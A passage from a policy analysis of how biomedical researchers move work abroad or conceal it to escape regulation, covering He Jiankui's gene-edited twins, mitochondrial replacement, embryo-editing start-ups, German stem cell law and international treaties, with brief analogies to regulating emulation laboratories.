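Clinics earn money from each new patient, so they can grow without grants or published results, and satisfied patients will lobby for them. Embryo-editing companies also hope to have paying customers, but a laboratory that moves abroad to study embryos usually has neither that income nor that support. This probably makes clinics harder to suppress than research, and an emulation company that sold a popular service would be more like a clinic in this respect.

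In other ways, clinics are easier to regulate than emulation laboratories. They must advertise to find patients, so Turner could count them with a search engine. Patients who are harmed or misled can complain to the FDA, talk to journalists or sue, and some have brought class actions over misleading claims. A laboratory that runs an emulated mouse on a rented server does not need to advertise, and the mouse cannot report mistreatment. An emulation regulator could not rely on advertisements and complaints, the evidence that eventually brought the clinics to court, so it would have to require laboratories to register and report their work.

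## What did He Jiankui evade, and where are embryo-editing companies going?

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that a woman in China had given birth to twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had edited. He lived in China, whose rules forbade the experiment, and he got past them mainly by deceiving the people who had to apply them. Some people call the experiment "ethical dumping", as Zou, Li and Tao (2025) note in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, but that term means taking an experiment to a country with laxer review when a stricter country would refuse it. A birth in Mexico in 2016 is a better example of crossing a border to escape a rule. The companies that now hope to edit embryos have talked about working abroad, but none is known to have started a pregnancy.

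### The experiment

He Jiankui earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and did further research at Stanford. In 2012 he returned to China to join a new university in Shenzhen, where a city programme reportedly gave him $6 million to get started. Cohen (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies*.

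He Jiankui planned to use CRISPR on IVF embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to establish an infection. Each couple in the trial had a father with HIV and a mother without it. The fathers were already unlikely to infect their children, because clinics can wash the virus from sperm before fertilisation. He wanted to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, and so from the stigma their fathers had faced. The children could pass the change on to their descendants. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's gene-sequencing company, told him that the experiment met no real medical need and that the treatment encouraged baseless fears about HIV.

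He Jiankui began recruiting in March 2017 with the help of an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, the parents were to receive IVF treatment, supportive care and daily allowances worth $40,000 in total, which may have impaired their judgement of the risks. Of the eight couples who enrolled, one dropped out, five did not conceive, and two conceived. The first woman to become pregnant had twins in October 2018, and the second had a child in 2019. He's own data showed that only one of the twins carried the edit in both copies of the gene, so the other was exposed to the risks of editing without gaining the protection.

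Xinhua (2019) reported that investigators had concluded that He Jiankui raised the money for the trial himself, but The Scientist reported that the government may have funded it.

### A forged approval

On 7 March 2017, He Jiankui applied to HarMoniCare, a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen, for ethics approval. In the form, he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. The form carried seven signatures, and the ethics committee's chair was a hospital administrator who had once been a director of He's company.

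After the births became public, the hospital denied that its committee had ever met to consider the trial and said it suspected that the signatures on the approval were forged. In January 2019, investigators from Guangdong province concluded that He had obtained forged ethics papers through other people, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). They also found that he had replaced the volunteers' blood test results with those of healthy people. China bans assisted reproduction for HIV-positive patients, and the authorities said He used the false papers and tests to get around that ban, as KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* explains. The court that later tried He found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they were edited,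 according to the South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

Outsiders have had little chance to check these findings. The investigators released no documents, and the court heard the case in private. The hospital and the government both had reasons to blame He Jiankui alone. He pleaded guilty, so the finding of forgery is probably right, but it is less certain that nobody at the hospital knew.

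### Who knew?

The trial was not much of a secret among scientists. Ryan Ferrell, who handled He's publicity, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known about the trial or suspected it, including several prominent Americans.

- Michael Deem, He's former doctoral supervisor at Rice, sat in on the first consent meeting in June 2017. His lawyers say he did not meet anyone whose embryos He edited. In an update to *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams relays a 2022 report that Deem regularly received data on the participants, which he denies. He has since left Rice, which held an ethics investigation.
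- Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, says he discouraged the experiment and then urged He to get proper approval. When He told him of the pregnancy, Quake congratulated him.
- Mello asked He to stop telling him about the trial, but remained an adviser to the company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.
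- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling He why the plan was wrong. He assumed he had talked him out of it and did not know that the trial had already started.

Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had also tried to dissuade He. As far as published accounts show, none of these people alerted a Chinese regulator. They may not have known whom to tell, and some believed a hospital had approved the trial. Even so, disapproving privately was no substitute for reporting the trial to someone with the power to stop it.

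The news broke just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, after a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found He's description of the project in China's official registry of clinical trials. The twins had been born more than a month earlier, so the registry exposed the experiment too late to prevent it.

At dinner with the summit's organisers, He said he had complied with all the criteria in two expert reports on heritable editing. One was a 2017 report by the American national academies, which had concluded that trials might be permissible under strict conditions. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, thinks this report helped give rise to the experiment by not drawing a clear enough line. Its authors reply that He ignored their conditions, and one of them, Alta Charo, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. She may well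 be right about He, but the report described its criteria as "necessarily vague", and He could decide for himself that he had met them. Such conditions restrain a researcher only if someone else judges whether he has met them.

### Concealment or jurisdiction shopping?

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court announced that it had sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang Yangfei, 2019) reports that two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The authorities also banned those involved for life from working in assisted reproduction. He had broken the 2003 ethical principles on embryo research, but these carried no penalties, so prosecutors relied on a general law against practising medicine without a licence.

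The evidence supports the common view that He Jiankui evaded oversight mainly by concealing his work. He had moved to China before scientists adapted CRISPR to edit human cells, so he did not choose the country for its embryo rules. An inspector who had seen all of his work would have found violations.

Weak enforcement still mattered. Zou and colleagues cite a Chinese professor's complaint that members of hospital ethics committees often held several other posts and had no relevant training, and that nobody clearly supervised them. A forged form had a good chance of passing in such a system, and the 2003 principles carried little punishment if the forgery was caught. The geneticist George Church suspects, without offering direct evidence, that the Chinese government knew all along, because He Jiankui was not especially secretive and the state watches its citizens closely.

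If Deem, an American professor, helped run a trial in Shenzhen that he could not have run in Texas, his part in it would be the splitting form of arbitrage, however He's own conduct is classified. What Deem did is still in dispute.

He also considered jurisdiction shopping for the business he hoped to build next. In August 2017 he asked Steve Lombardi, an American consultant, to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism". It would be based in China or in Thailand, where the rules might be more permissive. A year later he discussed opening a Chinese clinic with John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor. According to one of Cohen's sources, they later met officials in Hainan, a Chinese island province whose government wants to make it a centre for medical tourism.

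A trial with eight couples can stay hidden for a year or two, but a clinic has to advertise, so it needs a place where its service is lawful or at least tolerated. An emulation project could likewise start with a few concealed runs at home and look for a permissive country only when it had something to sell. A gate would therefore need to prevent forgery as well as relocation. In He's trial, the doctors had been misled about what they were implanting. A panel could make similar deception harder by confirming its approval directly to whoever supplies the computers.

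### How did China change its law?

China added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code in May 2020. That December it made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. A repeat of He's experiment would now be an offence in itself, even if a licensed doctor carried it out. Ethical guidelines from July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible and forbid it for now. Under the guidelines, that might change once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees.

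The most practical change is more recent. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which governs trials of new medical techniques, took effect on 1 May 2026. It expressly covers work on eggs, sperm or embryos that ends in implantation, and several of its rules address weaknesses that He exploited:

- Only hospitals in China's top grade may run such trials, and the person in charge must be a senior doctor who practises mainly at that hospital. He, a biophysicist, would not have qualified.
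- The hospital must file the approved plan with the national health ministry within five working days, and the ministry publishes the details. A forger would therefore have to deceive the ministry too, or skip the filing and hope that nobody checked.
- The ministry arranges its own assessment and must end a trial that poses major ethical risks.
- Hospitals must keep the records permanently if the research involves offspring.

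The hospital's own committees still decide first, and the ministry assesses the trial after they have approved it. Enforcement may also remain patchy because, according to BioEdge, Chinese regions and institutions differ in their capacity to govern research.

The regulation applies only within China, so it would not cover a Chinese team that implanted edited embryos in Thailand. Foreign groups that want to work in China face tighter limits. Only an organisation legally established in China may sponsor a trial, so a foreign start-up could not run one just by renting space in a Chinese hospital.

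After his release, He Jiankui returned to the laboratory to work on gene therapies, and in 2025 he said he would open a laboratory in the United States. But the authorities had taken his passport, according to Biopolitical Times' *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, published by an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing. Taking a passport can keep one well-known scientist from moving, but it is a blunt method and would be a troubling way for a government to restrain a whole field.

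### A baby made between New York and Mexico

John Zhang, the New York doctor who discussed a clinic with He, had already shown how to work across a border. In September 2016 *New Scientist* revealed that he had helped produce the first baby born through spindle transfer, a form of mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. In spindle transfer, an embryologist moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own chromosomes removed. The child has DNA from three people, although the donor's share is tiny. The procedure doesn't edit genes, but a girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

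The mother carried a genetic mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a severe disease of the nervous system, and had lost two children to it. Zhang's team prepared the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico, where a doctor placed it in her womb. Her son was born in April 2016. Cohen says Zhang worked in Mexico because the United States did not allow the procedure.

Zhang engaged in jurisdiction shopping by keeping the skilled laboratory step in New York and moving only the embryo transfer, the step that started a pregnancy, abroad. Nothing suggests that he would otherwise have risked doing the transfer in New York. If the American rule prevented one transfer at home and caused one in Mexico, leakage was 1.

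The FDA responded in August 2017 with a letter to Zhang. It objected that he had created the embryo in the United States and exported it without authorisation, and that he was still marketing the technique. The agency also noted that it had refused his company's request for a meeting about an American trial, because Congress had by then barred it from considering such work. The FDA imposed no fine. But its response shows a weakness in splitting work between countries, because the home regulator can act on the part done at home. If Zhang had done everything in Mexico, the FDA would have had much less to object to.

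In Britain, by contrast, Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 for women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and approves each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births to seven women. All eight babies were healthy at birth, and tests found either no faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood or levels well below those that usually cause disease. The team is following the children's development. The parents of the boy conceived in Mexico declined further mitochondrial testing unless he needed it medically, so other families can learn much less from his case.

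The British programme took ten years to go from the vote in Parliament to published results, a long wait for a woman who wants a child. It also did not end the market elsewhere. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have used similar techniques to treat infertility, a purpose British law does not allow. A licensed route can serve the patients it is designed for, but others still have a reason to travel.

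### What does the American rider forbid?

The FDA treats an edited embryo intended for pregnancy as an experimental medical product, so anyone who wants to use one must first apply to the agency. A trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that Congress has kept this process from starting for about a decade by adding a rider of roughly 100 words to a yearly spending law. The rider bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone intentionally gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change, and any such application counts as never received.

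Under the second provision, the application is legally treated as never received, so the 30-day review period never starts. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reading applications, a trial could begin after 30 days without an objection.

The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory research, so an American company may edit embryos as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy with them. It also stops the FDA from telling a company what evidence of safety it would want. Congress has to renew the rider every year, as it does the Dickey-Wicker amendment. If the rider lapsed, the FDA could again receive applications to implant edited embryos, but implantation would not automatically become legal, because the FDA could refuse them all.

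### What have the companies done?

At least three start-ups emerged in 2025 with ambitions to edit embryos for pregnancy. Their public statements are far ahead of their known results.

Preventive is a Californian company co-founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One of its advisers co-invented prime editing, a newer method that makes fewer unintended changes than the original CRISPR, although the commercial licences for it forbid heritable use. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, the company denied that it was working towards a baby and said it was doing only pre-clinical research, which comes before trials in people. There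 is no public evidence that it has a laboratory or a patient in the Emirates.

Bootstrap Bio has hired a chief scientist and opened a laboratory. In a podcast, its co-founder Chase Denecke suggested that the company might run gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras known for loose regulation of clinical studies. In 2025, Bloomberg reported, based on information given to investors, that the company might begin trials of edited embryos in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Unlike editing some of an adult's cells, editing an embryo would normally also affect the resulting person's children. The company is not known to have started either kind of trial.

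The entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had recently ended a relationship with He Jiankui, co-founded Manhattan Genomics in the summer of 2025 under the name Manhattan Project. She wanted to build a trillion-dollar business, according to Cross (2026) in *Q&A*. The company campaigned to revise the FDA rider and announced a team of scientific contributors, but it stopped work at the end of the year. Tie blamed a conflict between the founders. Her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, said the break was over a company Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. A Cayman company may serve tax or investment purposes, so it doesn't show that anyone planned to treat patients there.

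Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026 and said it would operate only in the United States, under independent ethics oversight. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September the company was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York. The company also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if new state or federal laws allow it.

Origin could stay in the country and still try to avoid the FDA's authority. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions. These laws generally let seriously ill people use drugs that have passed an early safety trial but do not yet have FDA approval. They fit embryo editing badly, because no edit has passed such a trial and an embryo is not a patient who has run out of options. But several states have passed laws for stem cell clinics that conflict with federal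 rules, and one of them could do the same for embryo editing. Origin could then operate in that state instead of going abroad.

The most explicit talk of going abroad came from a smaller company, Nucleostream. At a conference of enthusiasts in Berkeley in June 2025, its co-founder Max Berry raised the idea of implanting edited embryos in another country. He estimated that a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. No such project is publicly known.

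### Should there be a legal route?

Tie told NPR (2025) that her company wanted to do this work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The case for letting it try is that the present American rule prevents careful companies from submitting evidence for review but doesn't stop reckless ones from going to a country that requires none. Zhang's company asked the FDA for a meeting, and the agency had to refuse. Britain's experience with mitochondrial replacement suggests that a regulator can allow a procedure for limited uses, maintain those limits and learn from the results.

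Mitochondrial replacement had two advantages that embryo editing lacks. The women it was meant for often had no other dependable way to have a healthy, genetically related child, and embryologists could move chromosomes between eggs without cutting DNA. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening IVF embryos. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to fall ill, for example, about three in four embryos will be free of the disease. Screening fails only when every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that this affects fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The number is larger elsewhere. Perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa are certain to pass on sickle cell disease, but they are unlikely to be a Californian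 start-up's first customers.

A dozen births a year will not support a trillion-dollar business. Berry made this point in Berkeley, arguing that editing offers little benefit against disease and that its real use is enhancement, such as taller or more intelligent children. Bootstrap Bio makes a similar pitch on its website. Origin says it will stick to severe diseases, but when an interviewer asked Tie whether she would always oppose enhancement, she answered that the technology was not ready, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*. Once a route exists for narrow uses, investors will have reason to push for wider ones. Benjamin Hurlbut adds that reluctant parents might then feel pressure to use the technology, for instance to spare a child the discrimination they had faced themselves.

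Safety is the more immediate obstacle. The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely told NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) that when start-ups move fast and break things in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies". CRISPR can edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, or change them in different ways. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result from those cells doesn't show that the rest are sound. Newer methods are more accurate. A team at Columbia University reported in 2026 that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, worked efficiently and precisely in human embryos. But better accuracy only reduces the problem, because a clinic still can't check the whole embryo before starting a pregnancy.

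In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and the main American and international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They cited safety, the lack of medical need and the social risks, including the possibility that a privileged few could begin a new branch of human evolution. Their members develop treatments for people already born and would suffer from any public backlash against gene editing, so part of the industry has its own interest in restraining the rest. Paul Knoepfler, who helped to count the American stem cell clinics, called for a temporary moratorium in June 2026, after the Columbia results (Knoepfler, 2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*).

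The societies also estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to do the research needed to understand the risks fully. By their own estimate, a ten-year moratorium would end too soon. A limit tied to evidence would suit their argument better, but somebody would have to receive and judge that evidence, and the rider forbids the FDA to do so. Congress could let the agency review laboratory results and publish what it would require, while still forbidding it to authorise a pregnancy. Careful companies would then have a reason to stay and a standard to work towards. Companies that want to sell enhancement soon would have as much reason to leave as they do now.

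## Which rules follow research across a border?

Scientists and doctors who take their work abroad usually still depend on somebody at home. They may want to return without facing prosecution, keep a grant or a post, send cells back and forth, treat patients at home, or publish in a journal their colleagues read. Each of these needs gives a government, a funder or a company some control over what they do abroad.

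| Control | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | People who take part from home, and some public officials wherever they are | Publications, permit applications, informants |
| Conditions of funding or employment | Grant holders and staff | Accounts, progress reports, complaints |
| Import and export rules | Whoever sends or receives the cells | Permit applications, checks by institutions |
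| Refusal of market access | Anyone who wants to test or sell a treatment in the country | The application for a trial or a product |
| Patent licences | Companies that use the method where the patent applies | Company announcements, reports from rivals |
| Journal policies | Authors who want that journal's readers | Questions from editors and reviewers |

### How far does German criminal law reach?

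In 2000 the German scientist Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), a public funder, to support work on imported embryonic stem cells. Deriving such cells was already a crime in Germany, but the Embryo Protection Act did not mention imports. *The German Stem Cell Act*, by the law professor Jochen Taupitz, reports that some people took this omission as permission and others as an oversight. The foundation postponed its decision while parliament debated the question, and the debate led to the Stem Cell Act of 2002.

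One of the act's stated purposes is to stop demand in Germany from causing the destruction of embryos elsewhere. Parliament allowed imports only of lines that foreign laboratories had derived before 1 January 2002, six months before the act came into force, so that nobody could derive a line to order for a German customer. Anyone who imported or used embryonic stem cells without a permit risked up to three years in prison.

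The original act did not make clear whether "use" meant only use in Germany. Under general criminal law, a person who carries out part of an offence from Germany can be liable for all of it, even if a partner does the rest abroad. A scientist in Munich might therefore have committed a crime if a colleague in Boston used a newer stem cell line in their shared project, even though that was lawful in Boston. On a broad reading, the colleague might have committed one too.

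Public officials faced a stricter rule because German criminal law can apply to their acts abroad, and many university scientists count as officials. The Scientist reported that a legal opinion for the DFG concluded that stem cell researchers with professorships should be careful even in another country. Private citizens were much safer, because German law normally covers their acts abroad only if they are also crimes there. The act thus gave some scientists a reason to emigrate, and Ned Stafford wrote in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that this might be the only legal option for those who wanted to produce new lines.

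Taupitz cites no conviction for collaborating abroad, but he reports that German scientists hardly ever managed to join international projects. The DFG said in 2006 that it knew of scientists who had avoided the field or left it, though it blamed poor prospects and the field's bad reputation in Germany as well as the law. Both wanted looser rules. Even so, a threat of prison can plausibly deter people with careers to lose, even if prosecutors rarely or never carry it out.

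In 2008 parliament considered five bills, ranging from a complete ban on imports to repeal of both the cut-off date and the criminal penalty. One of the rival bills, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2008), described the threat of punishment for officials who joined research abroad as inappropriate. Members voted by 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and to limit the act to imports and to cells located in Germany. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), keeps both changes. A scientist in Germany can now work with a foreign partner who uses newer lines abroad. Helping to derive a new line abroad is still legally risky, because the Embryo Protection Act applies to anyone who takes part from Germany.

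There is little sign that the cut-off date has saved embryos in other countries. ZES's *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026), the annual report of the commission that reviews applications under the act, counts the new lines that laboratories worldwide described in journals. There were 726 from 2006 to 2010 and only 72 from 2021 to 2025. The commission attributes the decline to the hundreds of good lines that already exist. These worldwide totals don't show how many more lines German customers would have ordered without the cut-off date, but the number is probably small. Most of the recently approved German projects use lines that date from 1998. German demand is also modest. According to a government report to the Bundestag, there were 16 permits in 2022 and 2023 combined.

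The rule's drawbacks are easier to identify. In 2025 it stopped a German-Israeli project from using modified cells descended from an American line published in 2010. A scientist who starts work abroad on a newer line cannot continue that work after moving to Germany, and ZES thinks this may deter some people from coming. The DFG sent parliament and the research ministry a paper on reform in May 2026, according to its entry in the lobbying register, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026).

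### Funders and employers

A funder can set conditions on the work it pays for, wherever that work is done. The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, does not fund heritable genome editing, reproductive cloning or the creation of embryos solely for research. Applicants who plan work outside the Union must also confirm that it would be lawful in at least one member state. This prevents them from using European money for research that every member forbids, but it does little where members disagree, because one permissive member is enough to satisfy the condition.

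Breaches are harder to find when money passes through several institutions. In 2025 the NIH announced that American grant holders would no longer be allowed to fund foreign partners through subawards within the main grant. UMBC's *Updated Implementation Guidance of NIH Policy on Foreign Subawards for Active Projects* explains that partners would instead receive separate, linked awards, so that the agency could account for each dollar. Tracking NIH money more closely does not affect research that others fund, which was also a limit of Bush's stem cell policy.

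Employers can dismiss people for what they do abroad, but they often find out too late. He Jiankui's university in Shenzhen said he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, and it dismissed him in January 2019, after the twins had been born and provincial investigators had reported their findings. Rice University began investigating Michael Deem only after the news broke. The threat of dismissal is also weak against someone who has investors, and a company's founder has no outside employer who could dismiss them.

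### Cells and customers

Import and export rules apply to the material, so they can work even when the home country's law can't reach the researcher. Some of the broadest recent examples are American and are meant to protect security and privacy rather than embryos. In April 2025, a Justice Department rule began restricting bulk transfers of Americans' health and genomic data to six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

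The NIH then added a condition for the research it supports. UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)* explains that since 24 October 2025, laboratories may not share Americans' biological samples with institutions in those countries, apart from narrow, documented exceptions. One reason the NIH gives is that a sample can reveal a person's genome sequence. The policy applies even if the donor's name has been removed, and it covers eggs and sperm as well as blood and tissue, according to Indiana University (2025).

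The condition has two gaps. It applies only to samples that the NIH supports, so it may not cover a private fertility clinic. It also exempts cell lines that were commercially or publicly available before the policy began, according to the University of Iowa's *NIH Biospecimens Security Policy*. A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore obtain an older American line, or recruit its own donors, without anyone breaking the rule.

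The Justice Department's rule had its own gap, an exemption for FDA-regulated clinical trials. A company could still send American patients' cells to China for genetic engineering and then infuse them back into the patients in the United States. On 18 June 2025 the FDA announced that it was reviewing new trials of this kind. They would proceed only if companies showed that they had patients' ethical consent and were handling sensitive material in the United States. In a podcast the next day, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency was "not going to approve any more" such work in China. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Targets Gene Editing Clinical Trials in China and other “Hostile Countries”* (2025) reports that he also thought there was most likely "nothing nefarious going on".

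The FDA's announcement alleged that some trials had failed to tell patients where their cells were going, but Fierce Biotech's *FDA blocks new clinical trials that ship cells from US to China* notes that it gave no examples. A month later, it was still unclear whether the review had started or whether companies would get further guidance, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Joins the Data Security Program Conversation* (2025). The case is therefore better evidence that the FDA has power over these trials than that it has used that power successfully. A company needs the FDA's permission to treat Americans, and the agency can make that permission depend on where the company edits the cells, so it does not need to inspect a Chinese laboratory or prosecute its owner.

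This power depends on how much a company needs American customers. It has no effect on a Chinese company that edits Chinese patients' cells for sale in China. It would also be weak against heritable editing, because American parents could go to a foreign clinic and return with a child, whom no regulator could treat as an unapproved product.

### Licences and journals

A patent owner can refuse to let a company use a technique for certain purposes. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, licenses several CRISPR methods, and its licences bar heritable editing in humans. The restriction binds companies that the FDA could not reach, provided they work where the institute has a patent. The start-up Preventive, for example, would need different terms to use prime editing in embryos meant for pregnancy.

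Undark reports that non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need a written licence for internal research. A university laboratory could therefore develop a method for editing embryos without agreeing to the ban, though starting a pregnancy would be hard to describe as internal research. Patents are also national, last about 20 years and are enforced only if the owner is willing to sue. The institute chose to impose the ban and could drop it without a legislature's approval.

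Journals can influence research because scientists want recognition. Many require authors to name the committee that approved a study, and editors can reject work they consider unethical wherever it took place. He Jiankui sent his account of the twins to *Nature* and *JAMA*, and neither published it. But a rejection comes after the experiment, and other editors may disagree. In 2015 a Chinese team led by Junjiu Huang reported the first gene editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Huang said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper partly for ethical reasons. *Protein & Cell* then published it.

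The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing* suggests that leading journals ban offenders and people who knowingly help them, and that research groups slow these people's access to shared data. A ban on helpers might have mattered in He Jiankui's case, because several established scientists knew of his plans and cared about their reputations. The essay notes that China's blacklist has no official status abroad. Neither a blacklist nor a publication ban would deter a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

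### Are any international agreements binding?

The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, is the main binding agreement on heritable editing. It prohibits interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, as Patrick Foong explains in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. It also forbids creating embryos for research. Most European Union countries have ratified it, according to The Regulatory Review. Britain has not, because many there thought it too strict, and neither has Germany, where many thought it too lax. The United States, China and Australia are not parties either.

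The treaty binds governments, which must provide suitable penalties in their own law. It has no inspectors, and a citizen cannot bring a complaint under it to the European Court of Human Rights. The court can give advisory opinions on what the treaty means, but in 2021 it refused the first request for one. Countries therefore have leeway in applying the treaty. Greece ratified it in the 1990s, yet an Athens clinic later used spindle transfer, with a national authority's approval, to treat infertility. One could argue that the clinic's aim was a pregnancy and that the change to the child's mitochondria was only a side effect, and no international body has settled the question.

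A later protocol to the convention requires researchers in a country that has accepted it to follow its principles when they run a project in a country that has not. But the protocol excludes research on embryos outside the body, which is the kind most likely to move for legal reasons.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty banning the cloning of babies, which nearly every government could have accepted. The United States, Costa Rica and others pressed for the treaty to cover cloning for research as well, and the resulting disagreement prevented a binding ban on either. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a declaration asking states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China and South Korea voted against it and continued to allow research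 cloning. The declaration has no legal force, and governments interpreted its wording to suit their existing laws.

After He's experiment, the World Health Organization appointed a committee on genome editing, which reported in 2021. It recommended that research take place only in countries with working oversight, that trials be listed in an international registry, and that people have a confidential way to report work that may be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. The last proposal addresses a failure in He's case, when scientists who disapproved may not have known whom to tell. But the recommendations are not binding, and the WHO cannot punish countries or scientists who ignore them.

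According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Gary Marchant thinks a varied system with several centres of authority is more likely to work than a single code because cultures differ. Such a system can spread good practice, but a team can still avoid strict rules by moving its research to one permissive country.

### How many countries must refuse?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is a problem even when every government means well. In their model, several people or institutions each judge whether an action would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it alone. Every estimate has some error, and whoever is most optimistic is the most likely to act. The more deciders there are, the more likely a harmful project is to go ahead.

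Suppose 20 countries each consider the same project, and each has a probability of 0.05 of permitting it. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one permits the project is therefore:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If a treaty binds 15 of the countries to refuse, only five decisions are left:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23%

So a treaty that covers three-quarters of the countries still leaves almost a one in four chance that the project finds a home.

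The calculation assumes that the countries decide independently, which is unlikely because governments read the same expert reports and react to the same scandals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that opinion turns favourable everywhere, and that each country permits the project with probability 0.41 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't. Each country's overall probability is still 0.05, but the chance that at least one permits the project falls to 26%, or 14% with the treaty. If all 20 countries always made the same decision, the chance would be 5% with or without the treaty. But a government that sees others refuse may permit the project to attract investment, which would push the chance above 64%.

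The calculation also assumes that every country is equally likely to permit the project. In practice, the countries most willing to sign a ban are usually those least likely to permit it. Suppose 15 cautious countries would each permit the project with probability 0.01, and five keen ones with probability 0.17. The average probability is again 0.05.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one permits it, without a treaty | With 15 bound to refuse |
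|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally likely | 64% | 23% |
| Influenced by shared opinion | 26% | 14% |
| Independent, but only the cautious 15 sign | 66% | 61% |

In the last case, the treaty has 15 cautious members and achieves almost nothing. Getting one keen country to join would reduce the chance from 61% to 53%, more than all 15 cautious members reduced it together. A diplomat who wants to stop a project should therefore care less about the number of signatures than about signing up the few governments that would otherwise approve it.

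Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that anyone able to act alone give weight to the others' judgement, for example by following what the group would decide. This advice is sensible when they disagree about facts. But it would have discouraged Britain from being the first country to legalise mitochondrial replacement, a decision that led to healthy children. And if countries disagree about values, the one that permits a project may not have made an error.

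### Should a state reach abroad?

The Belgian bioethicist Guido Pennings argues in *Reproductive Tourism as Moral Pluralism in Motion* (2002) that whatever law a democracy chooses on fertility treatment, a minority of citizens will think it morally wrong. He regards travel as a safety valve because the majority keeps its law, the minority gets treatment elsewhere, and neither side has to defeat the other. He considers letting people go the minimum respect a state can show for their moral autonomy.

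Going abroad for treatment that is banned at home is easiest for people with money. This option may also make a bad law last longer, because the people with the most influence can avoid it. Yet to prosecute patients when they return, the authorities would have to investigate pregnancies and question families, which most people would find worse than the treatment. Several parts of Australia have made it a crime for residents to arrange commercial surrogacy abroad, but many couples have done so anyway, and prosecutors have hardly ever used these laws.

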